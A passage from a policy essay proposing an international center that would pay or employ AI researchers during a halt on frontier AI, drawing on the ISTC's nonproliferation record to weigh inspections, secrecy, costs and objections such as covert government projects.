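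A government could defeat this by saying that its experts had taken classified jobs. That would sometimes be true, since armies and intelligence agencies have legitimate secret work for AI experts. The center could not ask what the work was, but it could count the people who moved into it. If the number rose from 20 a year to 200, other governments would have grounds to ask for an inspection. Scher suggests international search warrants, modeled partly on the right to short-notice inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. No country has ever used that right, so a suspicious number might lead only to a diplomatic argument.

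The center would also have to protect company and government secrets. Projects could run on separate computers with no access to an employer's code. Where inspectors did need to examine code, Scher proposes having an AI system read it and report only possible violations. For interviews, Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. But as with Libya's minders, an official who is there to protect trade secrets could also stop the researcher from revealing a covert project, so participants would need a separate, anonymous way to report one.

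A recruiter could use the register of participants to find people to approach, and a hostile government could use it to find people to arrest or kill. The ISTC's records on Russia ended up in Russian archives, so the agreement should specify from the start who may read the register and who keeps it if the center closes.

### What the program would cost

If the center paid 10,000 people and spent $500,000 a year on each, with $300,000 for salary and the rest for benefits, computing and administration, it would spend $5 billion a year. The ISTC spent roughly $1 billion in its whole Moscow period, which lasted more than 20 years. By about the end of 2004, it had given $569 million to more than 50,000 scientists, or some $11,400 each. Supporting one AI researcher for a year would cost as much as the grants of 44 ISTC participants, before adjusting for inflation.

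The estimate could easily be too low. If participants used AI agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher did in October 2026, the agents alone would cost about $530,000 per person a year at list prices.

But most displaced AI researchers could find other work, so the center would not have to employ all of them. It could offer full-time posts to those without suitable jobs and pay the others a smaller sum for making the same disclosures and attending the interviews.

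| Version | Full-time posts at $500,000 | Disclosure payments at $20,000 | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone employed | 10,000 | None | $5 billion |
| Mixed | 2,000 | 8,000 | $1.16 billion |
| Disclosure only | None | 10,000 | $200 million |

The mixed version looks like the best value, because it would keep track of the same number of people for less than a quarter of the money. But the Iraqi stipends show a risk with the smaller payments. If nobody conducts the interviews or checks the answers, the center will be paying people it knows nothing about.

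For comparison, the Congressional Research Service reports that the United States spent around $1.65 billion in fiscal 2013 on all its threat reduction programs worldwide. Whether even the mixed version would be worth the money depends on how much it would reduce the danger, which nobody can measure in advance. If it lowered the yearly chance of a successful covert project by one percentage point, governments would be paying about $116 billion for each project prevented. People who think such a project could cause human extinction would consider that cheap. Governments might achieve more by spending the same money on finding secret data centers, and automation would strengthen that case every year.

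### Objections to paying AI experts

Paying people because they could do something dangerous looks like giving in to a threat, and it could encourage others to become dangerous enough to qualify. The center could avoid most of both problems by paying ordinary market rates for real work and basing eligibility on what people had done before a fixed date. George Soros's emergency grants similarly depended mostly on papers that scientists had already published. For AI, the date should come before negotiations on a halt begin, or researchers might join frontier companies just to qualify. Some unfairness would remain, because a former AI researcher would earn far more from public funds than a nurse who had also lost a job.

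A more serious problem is that civilian AI work would keep people's skills fresh. Albright's institute is right that knowledge can fade, and a researcher who spent ten years selling houses would be much less useful to a covert project. A halt would add to the problem, because skills would stay relevant for longer if the public frontier stopped moving. But without the program, most of these people would take private AI jobs, where they would keep the same skills and nobody would ask them questions. The center could also steer people toward work that uses their general abilities, such as analyzing medical data, and away from training large models. That would be safer but less attractive to the best researchers, who might turn it down.

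The objection is largely correct that a government could still order its own experts into a secret project. Saddam Hussein's government jailed the nuclear scientist Hussein Shahristani for 11 years after he refused to work on a bomb. Few people would take that risk, whatever a foreign sponsor was paying them. The program could make the order harder to hide, because the government would have to remove people from a register that other countries could see. It could also give experts a way to report the project before they were moved into it. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than any salary to someone in Shahristani's position. A government that expected this could keep its best experts off the register from the start. Their absence would be suspicious, but Russia kept its military biological institutes closed for years, and outsiders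 never learned for certain what was inside.

Finally, security services would probably treat the center as a cover for spying, as the FSB did with the ISTC. They would be partly right, because one of the center's purposes would be to find out what experts are doing. The best response is to state that purpose in the agreement and apply the same rules to both sides, so that Chinese inspectors interview researchers in California on the same terms as American inspectors interview researchers in Beijing, unlike the ISTC's audits, which ran in only one direction. Equal treatment would make the program easier for each government to defend, but it would also give each country's security service a reason to object.

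Participants would not be fully protected. Russia prosecuted Viktor Kudryavtsev over a joint project it had approved. A government that left an AI agreement could similarly punish people for disclosures it had once required. The agreement could forbid such prosecutions and require other members to take in anyone who faced one, but researchers who doubted those promises would still have good reason to tell the center as little as possible.
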